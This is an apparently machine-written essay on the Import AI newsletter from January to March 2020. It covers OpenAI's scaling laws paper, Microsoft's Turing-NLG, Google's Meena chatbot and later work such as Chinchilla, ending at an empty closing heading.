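# Import AI, January to March 2020: scaling laws, Meena and COVID-19

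## The newsletter, its author and its ideas at the start of 2020

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy that Jack Clark started in 2016, when he was a reporter at Bloomberg. Each issue covers several new papers, datasets, products and policy documents, and for most of them Clark adds a paragraph on why they matter. Thirteen issues, numbers 179 to 191, came out between January 6 and March 30, 2020. During those weeks OpenAI published its scaling laws paper, Google presented the chatbot Meena, Microsoft announced the language model Turing-NLG, and the coronavirus spread from China to the rest of the world.

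By April 2018, "more than ten thousand experts" read the newsletter, according to a biography of Clark that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published for a hearing. The figure probably came from Clark himself and was almost two years old by January 2020. The newsletter was a side project throughout. In *Import AI 187*, Clark (2020) wrote that the issue was short because he had been in Paris speaking about AI policy at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

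### Clark's post at OpenAI

In the fourth issue of Import AI, Clark announced that he had joined OpenAI as "Strategy and Communications Director". He described the job as explaining AI to journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested, and said he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. Sizzltek Wiki's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, dates his arrival to 2016.

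Sources differ on Clark's title by early 2020. His original title, Strategy and Communications Director, appears in the 2018 House biography and in the notes to Gradient Dissent's podcast episode of April 22, 2020, *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use*. In a later note on the newsletter's Substack page, Clark calls himself OpenAI's former Policy Director but gives no dates for that post. The podcast notes are the evidence closest in time, so "Strategy and Communications Director" is the safer title for the first quarter of 2020. However, guest biographies can be out of date, and he may already have moved to the policy post.

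Under either title, Clark worked for OpenAI, which published the scaling laws paper, and part of his job was to present the organisation to the public. This is a possible conflict of interest, and two items show how it could arise in practice. In *Import AI 181*, Clark (2020) summarised the Windfall Clause, a proposal from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under which AI companies would promise in advance to share part of any enormous profits. He added in parentheses that OpenAI passes equity returns above 100 times the investment to its non-profit by default, and so has "arguably, already implemented a Windfall Clause equivalent". The item does not mention that he worked there.

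The other case is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and released in stages. In *Import AI 183*, Clark recounted that release in the third person, as an outside reporter would. On the podcast, according to the transcript in Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, he told the story as "we" and conceded that OpenAI had been mistaken to judge GPT-2 partly by the dangers of later and stronger models. Regular subscribers would have known that he worked at OpenAI, but new ones might not have. An employee with this conflict of interest may favour his employer's papers, or may leave them out to avoid seeming to favour them.

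### What an issue contains

Most of an issue consists of short research items, all built in much the same way. In the item on DroneVehicle in *Import AI 188* (Clark, 2020), for example, the headline is followed by a joke between ellipses ("All watched over by flying machines of loving grace"). Clark then reports that researchers at Tianjin University had released 15,532 pairs of colour and infrared drone photographs, with labels on 441,642 vehicles. Under the heading "Why this matters", he observes that the same capability serves both surveillance and traffic analysis. The item ends with a link to the paper.

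Clark mostly repeats the researchers' own figures, but he sometimes checks things himself. In *Import AI 179*, Clark (2020) found that the code for AraNet, a set of tools for analysing Arabic text, was not yet online, and emailed the researchers to tell them. In *Import AI 185*, Clark (2020) tried a search engine for satellite images and thought it worked better in use than its test scores suggested.

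On January 20 he added "Import A-Idea", a short essay about an idea rather than a paper, as what he called a weekly experiment. Essays followed in the next two issues, but the February 10 issue had none. Most issues end with "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story with a list of the things that inspired it. The narrator of the January 27 story is a fire alarm that has become conscious and keeps quiet so that the repairman will not replace it.

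Between the research and the fiction there is usually a policy section by Matthew van der Merwe, which Clark introduces with "I (lightly) edit them". Van der Merwe summarises one or more documents and often adds a verdict. *Import AI 180* (Clark, 2020) carried his account of a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In *Import AI 186* (Clark, 2020), van der Merwe answered an American complaint that the European Commission's split between high-risk and low-risk AI was too blunt. He replied that many countries forbid driving without headlights at night, although no clear line divides night from day. *Import AI 189* (Clark, 2020) printed his cautious welcome for a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requiring researchers to write about the broader impact of their work. Clark occasionally interrupts, as in issue 185, where he inserted a bracketed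 "Jack's take" against cuts to American science budgets. Some issues, including number 188 and *Import AI 184* (Clark, 2020), have no policy section.

### Two policy items of February 3

Van der Merwe's section in issue 183 covers two papers on the ethics of AI. The first, *Beyond Near and Long-Term* by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, deals with the habit of sorting researchers into those who worry about present-day AI and those who worry about its distant future. They argue that this division runs together four separate choices:

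- whether to study current technology or much more advanced systems;
- whether to look at immediate effects or at effects in the far future;
- whether to stay with well-understood problems or take on speculative ones;
- whether to consider harms of every size or put the very large ones first.

Someone who studies how today's recommendation algorithms might affect politics over fifty years is "near-term" on the first point and "long-term" on the second, so neither of the old labels fits her. Van der Merwe adds his own suggestion of treating the whole field as an investment portfolio and asking how much work each problem should get. People will still disagree about the answer, but they can identify what they disagree about. How much speculative work to fund depends on how much risk one is willing to take, and the balance between current and advanced systems depends on how fast one expects AI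 to progress.

The other paper is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* by Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Alignment means getting an AI system to act according to human aims or values. Gabriel separates the technical problem of building a system that reliably follows the values it is given from the normative problem of deciding which values it should be given. One example of the technical problem is building an agent that does not resist when its designers change its goals.

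The two problems affect each other. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, which suits a moral theory such as classical utilitarianism, where the goal is also to maximise a total. A theory built on rights fits less easily, because a right usually limits what one may do in pursuit of a total. An engineer who picks a training method may therefore unintentionally narrow the choice of ethics.

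On the normative side, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than trying to find the correct moral theory and program it in. This is the old problem of political liberalism, and he finds voting, deliberation and bargaining promising ways to reach such principles. His approach avoids having to settle moral philosophy first, but it still needs a procedure for weighing people's views that they will accept as fair, and they may disagree about fairness too.

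### The issues of the quarter

| Issue | Date (2020) | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 179 | January 6 | Arabic text analysis; deepfakes for consumers; DeepMind's breast cancer screening |
| Issue 180 | January 13 | Farm photographs; X-ray security; a walking robot on sale; publication and misuse |
| Issue 181 | January 20 | Essay on "chiplomacy"; lessons for robotics from computer vision; Windfall Clause |
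| Issue 182 | January 27 | Essay on the industrialization of AI; a Dutch language model; hardware benchmarks |
| Issue 183 | February 3 | Meena; drones in coronavirus areas; essay on simulated data; ethics and alignment |
| Issue 184 | February 10 | The cost of running GPT-2; Facebook's translation data; AI in the command line |
| Issue 185 | February 17 | Satellite image search; GPT-2 poems; a British report on AI in public services |
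| Issue 186 | February 24 | Deepfakes in an Indian election; smaller Transformers; the EU white paper |
| Issue 187 | March 2 | Robot tests at a vision conference; a Transformer for molecules |
| Issue 188 | March 9 | Drones; Microsoft's security grants; publication norms |
| Issue 189 | March 17 | Protein generation; AlphaFold and the coronavirus; a test of generalization |

Numbers 190 and 191 followed on March 23 and March 30.

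### Language models in January 2020

Many of these items concern language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and give a probability for every possible next piece. A language model writes by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Clark explains this process in issue 189 using ProGen, a model from Salesforce and Stanford that works on amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Its makers describe the same steps: "We sample from that distribution and then update the context sequence".

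A parameter is an adjustable number inside such a model. The equation of a straight line has two, for slope and height, and ProGen has 1.2 billion. In January 2020 models were usually compared with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Megatron, from the chipmaker Nvidia, which has 8.3 billion. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2 takes up about six gigabytes and Megatron about 33. That is why Clark, summarising an article on the website Towards Data Science, listed size among the problems with putting GPT-2 into a product.

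Compute, the amount of calculation, was another item on that list. Producing each token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about three billion operations for GPT-2. Training repeats a heavier version of this over a huge body of text. Clark noted that training a model was expensive and running it was cheap, and wondered how the economics would change if running it became expensive too.

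Researchers grade a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text. The loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If a model gives the next two words in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have predicted the text better, with a lower average loss of 0.69 and a lower perplexity of 2.

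An item in issue 186 illustrates these quantities. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, compares every position in a text with every other, so a passage of 1,000 pieces needs about a million comparisons. Researchers at Amazon built a "dilated" version that compares each position with only a few others. With ten comparisons per position, the same passage would need 10,000. Clark reports that the dilated model was about 70% smaller and scored 110.92 on a standard test, compared with 103.72 for the full model. He does not name the measure, but researchers normally report perplexity on that test. If these scores are perplexities, the dilated model's loss was only 0.07 higher.

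In issue 188, Clark estimated that such models could produce "human-grade synthetic text (for certain short lengths)". In an experiment covered in issue 185, researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on poems sorted by emotion and asked ten people what the generated poems made them feel. The readers' answers matched the intended emotion 87.5% of the time for sadness and 85% for joy, but only 32.5% for trust. GPT-2 was also used in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that the model generates as the player goes along. In the Tech Tale of February 3, a man steals a lost model for a billionaire's art show, and the billionaire can hardly believe its size, which Clark set at 14 billion parameters.

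### The industrialization of AI

Clark's essay of January 27 describes how AI work was changing as a trade. Chief executives and their publicists liked to call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" to convey its power, but Clark thought they had left out the inequality and shifts of power that an industrial revolution brings. His own term was "the industrialization of AI", which he defined as the passage from an "artisanal, craftsperson-based profession to a repeatable, professional-based profession". He attributed this change to improving tools and growing investment in data and compute, which require capital.

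His evidence is a change in frameworks, the software libraries that handle the routine mathematics of neural networks. The early ones, such as Theano and Lasagne, came from individuals and students at universities. TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook, displaced them. This is a fair example of the first driver. The essay gives no figures for the second, the growth in spending, although Clark's question about power depends much more on spending.

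Clark writes that industrialization produced the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed machines), populist anger, and a concentration of political power among the owners of capital. He thinks "it stands to reason" that AI will do at least the same. He is arguing by analogy and does not explain how AI would concentrate power. His reasoning is presumably that when good research needs expensive data and compute, those who can pay for them decide what gets built.

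The frameworks only partly fit that story. Google and Facebook gave theirs away, so a student in 2020 could start with better tools than a well-funded laboratory had a few years earlier. The newsletter had other examples of wider access. Elsewhere in the January 27 issue, Clark credited industrialization with the open datasets and vision techniques behind Space-Eye, a European project to spot refugee boats in satellite photographs. Two weeks later, he reported that Google was renting out time on better AI hardware for $9.99 a month.

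Concentration looks more plausible for the largest models and for the chips they run on. A week before the essay, Clark had described an Amazon product-search model trained on several languages at once, whose accuracy tended to rise with each language added. That favours whoever already has the most data. He asked whether it was right that only private companies were building such useful models at that scale, and whether a government could pay for its own, perhaps to understand the questions its citizens ask about public services. His essay in the same issue was about states fighting over chips, and he expected this century's "tech-resource wars" to be worse than the struggles over oil in the last century.

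## How Import AI handled the scaling laws paper and Turing-NLG

On January 23, 2020, four days before Clark's essay on industrialization, ten researchers at OpenAI posted a paper on how a language model's loss falls as the model, its data and its compute grow. On February 10, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, then the largest known language model. Issues 182 to 187 and 189 to 191 of Import AI contain no item on either. Of the quarter's issues, only 188 could contain one.

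In the autumn, Clark mentioned neither the scaling laws paper nor Turing-NLG in *Import AI* 216 to 219, although he was by then writing about model size. In issue 218 he reported that Nvidia had raised the consistency of machine-written stories from 74.5% to 93.0% by enlarging a model from 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters. He commented that for language models, "bigger really does seem to be better". GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had presented in May, prompted an item in issue 215 on the "scaling hypothesis", the view that simple neural networks could reach general intelligence if they became large enough. According to the item, the hypothesis had few supporters outside OpenAI.

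### What OpenAI measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers on a collection of web pages containing about 23 billion tokens, then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. In each set of runs they limited one resource and supplied plenty of the others. To isolate the effect of size, for example, they trained networks of many sizes on the whole collection until the loss had almost stopped falling. The results fitted three equations of the same form:

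- with N parameters and ample text, loss = (Nc / N)^0.076;
- with D tokens of text and a large enough model, loss = (Dc / D)^0.095;
- with C units of compute, split in the best way between model size and length of training, loss = (Cc / C)^0.050.

Nc, Dc and Cc are constants fitted to the measurements, and Nc is about 88 trillion. N excludes the parameters that only convert tokens into numbers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the first equation gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of 10. With 15 billion parameters, the loss would be 1.93 and the perplexity 6.9. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16%.

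| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

These returns are poor by most standards, but their regularity made them valuable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Before paying to train a very expensive model, a laboratory could train a series of small ones cheaply, fit a line to their losses, and estimate how well the large one would predict text.

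The shape of the network hardly affected its performance when the number of parameters stayed about the same. A wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 layers. Engineers could therefore build larger models instead of searching for the ideal proportions. Clark's January essay described a shift from craft to profession, and the scaling laws would have been better evidence of it than the software frameworks he cited, because they replaced some of the engineers' judgement with a formula.

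Kaplan and colleagues also advised that someone with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large, train it on only about 1.9 times as much text, and end training well before the loss stopped falling. Large models learned more from each token, so a large model that stopped early beat a small one trained to the end. The researchers had no theory to explain the equations, and they knew that the trends must level off somewhere, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. They estimated that the equations would begin to contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters.

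All of this concerns loss, an average over a large amount of text. A 16% lower loss does not show whether the model can now translate Bengali or add two numbers, since sums make up a tiny part of that average. Kaplan and colleagues left open how far the steady fall in loss would carry over to particular tasks. In issue 189, Clark asked a broader version of this question, "How far can function-approximation get us?" His colleagues had published a partial answer for text prediction almost eight weeks earlier.

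### Turing-NLG

Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) announced a 78-layer Transformer with 17 billion parameters, about twice as many as Megatron and eleven times as many as GPT-2. The model was larger than the fictional one in Clark's story from the week before. It also generated the short summary at the top of the announcement.

Microsoft compared Turing-NLG with Megatron on two standard tests. On WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, Turing-NLG had a perplexity of 10.21 and Megatron 10.81. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, Turing-NLG was right 67.98% of the time and Megatron 66.51%. Turing-NLG held the record on both, but by small margins. Its loss on WikiText-103 was about 2.4% lower than Megatron's, whereas the size equation predicts a fall of about 5% when the number of parameters doubles. The comparison is rough, because the equation applies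 to models trained almost until they stop improving and tested on text similar to their training data.

Microsoft put more emphasis on what Turing-NLG could do after further training on a specific task. Its researchers trained the model to answer questions in complete sentences and summarise documents, and reported that larger models needed fewer examples to learn such tasks. They concluded that training one large model and sharing it among many products was more efficient than training a new one for each.

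Fitting the model into memory was the hard part. During training, a computer must store each parameter, the direction in which to adjust it, and a running record of past adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes. Training 17 billion parameters therefore required about 272 gigabytes, while the graphics processors Microsoft used held 32 at most. Engineers usually split a model across several processors, then ran many copies of it at once on different text. Each copy kept its own full record of past adjustments, so most of this data was duplicated. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software used a method called ZeRO to divide the record among the copies. Engineers could then split the model across four processors instead of 16, and train with 256 processors in total instead of the 1,024 that Megatron's software alone would have needed.

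Microsoft published DeepSpeed for anyone to use but kept Turing-NLG private, offering academics a demonstration. The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* (2020) mocked the company for bragging about a system that it refused "to let out of the lab", and joked that the publication had also invented a warp drive that nobody could see. Microsoft had separated the two sides of the trade that Clark's January essay described, giving away the tools and keeping the model that its capital had produced. The case would have been relevant to his question about whether only private companies should build such models.

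### Who did report them

The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of AI safety research, made the scaling laws paper a highlight of issue 87 in February, under the title *What might happen as deep learning scales even further?* The equations were directly relevant to how soon very capable systems might arrive, a question its readers already cared about.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who published a monthly newsletter of links, advertised *February 2020 News* (2020) as having "links on AI scaling and disasters". *May 2020 News* (2020) had a heading called "Matters Of Scale" and a long essay on GPT-3 and what further scaling might bring. He moved the newsletter to Substack that month because it had reached his old provider's limit of 5,000 subscribers, about half the readership Clark's biography had given for Import AI two years earlier.

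The Batch, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, covered Turing-NLG late. *Bigger is Better* opens by saying that Microsoft had held the size record "but not for long", and compares the field to an arms race. It mainly argues that more parameters, training data and compute are all better. Those are the three quantities in the scaling laws, but the article omits the exponents, so a reader cannot tell how much performance improves or how many more resources that takes.

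### What Clark wrote about the cost of scale

Issue 184 came out on the day Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. Clark worried in it about the cost of running GPT-2, which had less than a tenth of Turing-NLG's parameters, and pointed to AI Dungeon as a product whose makers already knew how expensive this was. The scaling laws make his worry more precise. A company that makes its model ten times larger needs ten times as much computation for every word it serves, and the loss falls by 16%. Kaplan and colleagues had worked out how to get the lowest loss from a training budget, but their calculation leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards.

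In May, Clark and 30 co-authors published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They estimated that the full model used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, or a few cents' worth of electricity. The estimate covers only energy, and a customer must also pay for the processors. In issue 215 Clark still called GPT-3 "expensive and challenging to run" when he reported on researchers in Munich who had matched it on a set of language tests with a model of 223 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size. Their model scored 74.0, against GPT-3's 71.8, after 32 training examples. Clark expected the small model to be less versatile, but thought that giant models gave other people a reason to look for cheaper ways to get the same result.

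Clark had made a similar argument in February, when he wrote about Amazon's slimmed-down Transformers in issue 186. He proposed tracking efficiency gains alongside the abilities of the largest systems, to get a better idea of the economics of using them. The scaling laws gave researchers a baseline for this tracking, since a new method is an advance if it reaches a lower loss than the curve predicts for the same compute.

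In *Import AI 191*, Clark also described a contest closely related to the subject of the OpenAI paper. The new Hutter Prize offered €500,000 for compressing the first gigabyte of Wikipedia into a smaller file than anyone had managed. Compression and language modelling are the same problem. A program that gives the next character a probability of 1/4 can store it in two bits, and one that gives it 1/2 needs only one bit, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The entry to beat was 116,673,681 bytes, or about 0.93 bits for each byte of text.

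The rules, however, excluded the method that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Contestants had 100 hours on a single processor core, less than ten gigabytes of memory, and a file size limit that included the decompression program. GPT-2's parameters would have taken up six gigabytes, six times the size of the text. Clark compared compression with the "memory palaces" people use to remember things, and did not mention language models.

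Clark's most revealing item on cost was about Starsky Robotics, which had tried to automate trucking with a mix of self-driving software and remote human drivers, and shut down in March 2020. He recounted in *Import AI 190* that the company had expected AI to improve exponentially and instead met "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems". It estimated that making software statistically reliable takes ten to 1,000 times as much effort as making it work sometimes. It had also spent most of its resources on safety between September 2017 and June 2019, but neither investors nor the press gave it much credit. Clark mentioned an online allegation that Starsky's software was immature and its training images badly labelled. He thought this mattered little, because other companies had made complaints like Starsky's and self-driving cars were plainly not on the roads.

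He then recalled assuring his partner in 2015 that by about 2020 they could do without an ordinary car. "Gosh, how wrong I was!" he wrote. He had been impressed by new capabilities and had thought too little about how robust they were. Watching OpenAI's robotics team struggle for years had since humbled him.

Starsky's complaint sounds like the scaling laws, where each equal reduction in loss takes several times as much compute as the last. Yet OpenAI took its curve as a reason to spend more. One explanation is that errors matter less in a language model than in a self-driving truck. A language model that predicts text a little better is immediately a little more useful, and a person can discard a bad paragraph. A truck that makes 16% fewer mistakes still needs someone watching it, so the company earns nothing from that improvement until it has made many further improvements. OpenAI also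 had measurements it could use to estimate roughly how much the next increase in spending would improve its model, and Starsky apparently did not.

In March, Starsky predicted that fully self-driving vehicles were another five to ten years away, which was too pessimistic even for cars. Clark reported in issue 218 that Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in October, though only in a limited area around Phoenix, Arizona.

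### From GPT-3 to Chinchilla

GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling laws. Kaplan and Clark both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which appeared little more than four months after Kaplan's paper on scaling laws. Brown and colleagues cited Kaplan's paper as a reason to expect gains from size and listed Turing-NLG as the largest model before theirs. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the loss stayed close to the predicted line, departing slightly at the largest scale.

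Clark returned to the difference between loss and ability after leaving OpenAI and helping to found the AI company Anthropic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, argued that developers could predict how a model's loss would fall and still be surprised by what it could do. In one example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got about 8% of three-digit addition problems right, and the version with 175 billion got about 80%. The size equation predicts only an 18% fall in loss between the two. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a company may release a system before anyone, including its regulators, knows what it can do.

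Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps result from how answers are scored. Suppose the answer to a sum has three digits and is marked right only if all three are correct. A model with 43% per-digit accuracy will score 8%, and one with 93% will score 80%. Per-digit accuracy has roughly doubled, while the score has risen tenfold. This accounts for much of the abruptness, but a forecaster would still need to know in advance how per-digit accuracy depends on loss, and users need the whole answer to be right.

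*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned the advice on model size. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of different lengths. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments made at each step of training, and it should shrink on a schedule that matches the length of the run. The mismatch made shorter training look worse than it was and distorted the balance between size and text.

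DeepMind tested the correction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute. Because it was smaller, Chinchilla was also cheaper to run, which partly answers Clark's question from issue 184. The correction did not change the broader 2020 finding that loss falls predictably with scale.

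Under the compute equation in the 2020 scaling laws paper, a laboratory that doubled its compute every year would lower its loss by about 3.4% a year. To make ten years of that progress in one year through compute alone, it would need to increase its compute about 1,000-fold. If loss suddenly began to fall much faster, better training methods or data would therefore be a more likely cause than compute alone.

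## Meena and whether curve fitting can produce conversation

Clark opened issue 183, on February 3, 2020, with Meena, a chatbot that Google had presented six days earlier. His headline was "Can curve-fitting make for good conversation?" He used "curve-fitting" to mean adjusting a general mathematical function until it matches a large set of examples, without handwritten rules or knowledge of the subject. Clark thought Meena talked well and seemed able to make up jokes, judging by the transcripts Google had put online. He quoted an exchange in which a person asks whether horses go to Harvard and Meena answers that they go to "Hayvard". He ended the item by asking how close "massively-scaled function approximation" could get to "human-grade conversation", and whether it could get there at all.

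Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) printed more of the exchange in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. In it, Meena had already mentioned a cow that studied "Bovine sciences" at Harvard. They could not find the joke in the training data, so Meena may well have made it up. However, they had picked this conversation by hand to show the model at its best. In a less flattering conversation, Meena told the old joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", then gave the same punchline to jokes about a chicken and a mouse until the person wrote "i think i broke you".

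### How Meena learned to reply

Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2. Google trained it on 341 gigabytes of text, about 40 billion words, from public conversations on social media. Adiwardana and colleagues treated each message in a thread as a correct reply, and up to seven messages before it as its context. They removed messages containing web addresses, messages by authors with "bot" in their names, and anything a commercial filter rated as potentially offensive. This left 867 million examples. Training took 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, and the model went through the examples 164 times.

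One part of the network reads the conversation and a second, much deeper part writes the reply. Both use the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer that Google found by automated search, in which a program generates many slightly different networks, tests them, and makes new variants of the best. Clark found it interesting that Meena depended so much on a component designed this way, though an ordinary Transformer came close, with a perplexity of 10.7 compared with 10.2 for the evolved one after the same number of training steps.

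The method of choosing a reply mattered more. Many chatbots searched for the most probable reply, which tends to be dull. When Meena used this method to answer why it liked the ocean, it produced "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and several near-copies. One reply drawn at random instead mentioned snorkeling and a move to Hawaii to study marine biology. The researchers got better results by drawing 20 complete replies at random and keeping the most probable, which raised Meena's score by about ten percentage points over drawing only one.

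### The score and the newsletter's figures

That score is the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Paid raters decide whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to the conversation. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit many other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer is both. If raters call eight of a chatbot's ten replies sensible and five specific, its SSA is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%.

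Google's researchers added the second question because a chatbot can do well on the first by being vague. To demonstrate this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

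The researchers measured SSA in two ways. In one test, each chatbot replied to a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. In the other, people chatted freely with each one for 14 to 28 turns. Clark took his figures for Meena and for people from the free chats, and those for the two rival chatbots from the fixed set.

| | SSA on fixed prompts | SSA in free chat | Clark's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 86% | 86% |
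| Meena, full version | – | 79% | 79% |
| Cleverbot | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| DialoGPT | 51% | 48% | 51% |

Meena still leads by a wide margin, but its advantage over Cleverbot shrinks from 35 points to 23, and Cleverbot moves ahead of DialoGPT. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that Cleverbot did better in free chat because it could steer towards familiar topics and because many turns were greetings and goodbyes.

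SSA measures truth and consistency only loosely. Raters were supposed to reject false or contradictory replies, but they relied on common sense, and the fixed prompts included no sums or harder factual questions. Meena told one person that it had heard a joke in the food court at the mall. The reply is specific and would be sensible from a human, but it is false. The free chats were also too short to test whether Meena would remember what it had said much earlier and stay consistent with it. Raters agreed only 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific.

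Google's most important finding for Clark's question was that versions of Meena with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA. Across the eight versions compared in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). Researchers can calculate perplexity automatically, whereas SSA requires hundreds of human judgements for each version. Together with the scaling laws, this correlation gave a reason to expect better conversation from larger models. But all eight versions were trained on the same data, and Google's researchers did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

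The best version that relied on training alone scored 72%. The other seven points came from changes that did not improve perplexity. Adjusting the random sampling of replies added two points, and a rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn added five. Google wrote that rule by hand, although Clark had remarked on the absence of "handwritten systems" in this kind of work. The rule closed more than a third of the gap between the trained model's score and people's.

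### Who could use the models

Clark also compared how developers had released their language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, along with research on its biases and its potential for misinformation. Microsoft released DialoGPT without the software for generating replies, to discourage opportunistic misuse. Nvidia described Megatron but, according to Clark, released no part of it. Google published Meena's transcripts but withheld a demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that the company might release the model to researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

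These decisions also limited what outsiders could check. Google's researchers had to write their own software to generate DialoGPT's replies, so DialoGPT's low score may partly reflect that software. Nobody outside Google could repeat the test of Meena. But the risks of release were real. In a later issue that mentioned Meena, Clark reported that South Korean authorities were investigating Scatter Lab, a company that had released its own chatbot.

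Google's next major dialogue model was LaMDA, which had up to 137 billion parameters, about 53 times as many as Meena. *LaMDA* (2022) added a third quality, interestingness, to the two in SSA. It found that making the model larger improved conversation quality much more than safety or factual accuracy. Training the model further on examples labelled by people, and letting it use a search system, a translator and a calculator, improved those more. In 2023 a version of LaMDA powered Bard, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT.

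### Curve fitting in simulators

The term "curve fitting" was a criticism before Clark adopted it. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) credits the comparison to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl argued that AI had been in a rut for decades and that machines needed to learn to ask why things happen.

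Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, gives a simple example of how curve fitting fails. A basic neural network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it outputs 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. The function it learned works near those examples and breaks down away from them. Whether curve fitting is enough for a task therefore depends heavily on how well the training examples cover the situations the system will have to handle.

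Developers can improve the coverage by manufacturing examples. Clark's essay in issue 183 describes developers who pay for computers to simulate a world, train a system in it, and then use the system in reality. He called this a form of arbitrage, since the compute costs less than collecting the same data from the real world. Many also vary the simulated textures and physics at random, so that reality is more likely to fall within the range of what the system has seen. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way. The same issue covers researchers in Montreal who wanted to show people what their streets would look like in a flood. They found 2,000 real photographs insufficient and added 1,000 pairs of images from a video game engine.

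Clark proposed calling a task "simcomplete" if simulation alone could prepare a system for it, and "simhard" if it needed real data. By that definition, conversation was simhard in 2020. Google had no program that could imitate how people talk, so it needed 867 million real examples.

In issue 185, Clark covered a case where curve fitting works very well. Scientists often use simulators that take hours or days to run. In *Up to two billion times acceleration of scientific simulations*, Kasim, Watson-Parris and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to imitate ten of them, in fields from astrophysics to climate science. Each network learned from pairs of the original simulator's inputs and outputs. One climate simulation took about 1,150 hours on a single processor core. The network was 110 million times faster on the same kind of processor, taking about 0.04 seconds, and more than two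 billion times faster with a graphics card.

The researchers had only 39 runs of the climate simulator and trained the network on about half of them, but its output generally matched the simulator's closely. The speed-up doesn't count the roughly 45,000 processor hours those runs took, so the method saves computing time only for a scientist who needs many more runs. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Building high accuracy emulators for scientific simulations with deep neural architecture search*, a title that no longer included the two billion figure.

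Clark wrote that the networks were at least comparable to the real simulators and at best "far superior". This is a mistake, because the researchers used the simulators' output as the correct answer, which a network could at most match. The networks did outperform other methods of imitating simulators, with errors up to 14 times lower than those of the best method that did not use deep learning.

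Clark concluded that if deep learning is basically curve fitting, the work shows "just how useful that is". He was right about simulators, but they suit curve fitting unusually well. The ones in this work had between three and 14 inputs, and the scientists could choose examples from across the range they cared about, whereas people can bring up anything in a conversation.

### Marcus's objection and Clark's reply

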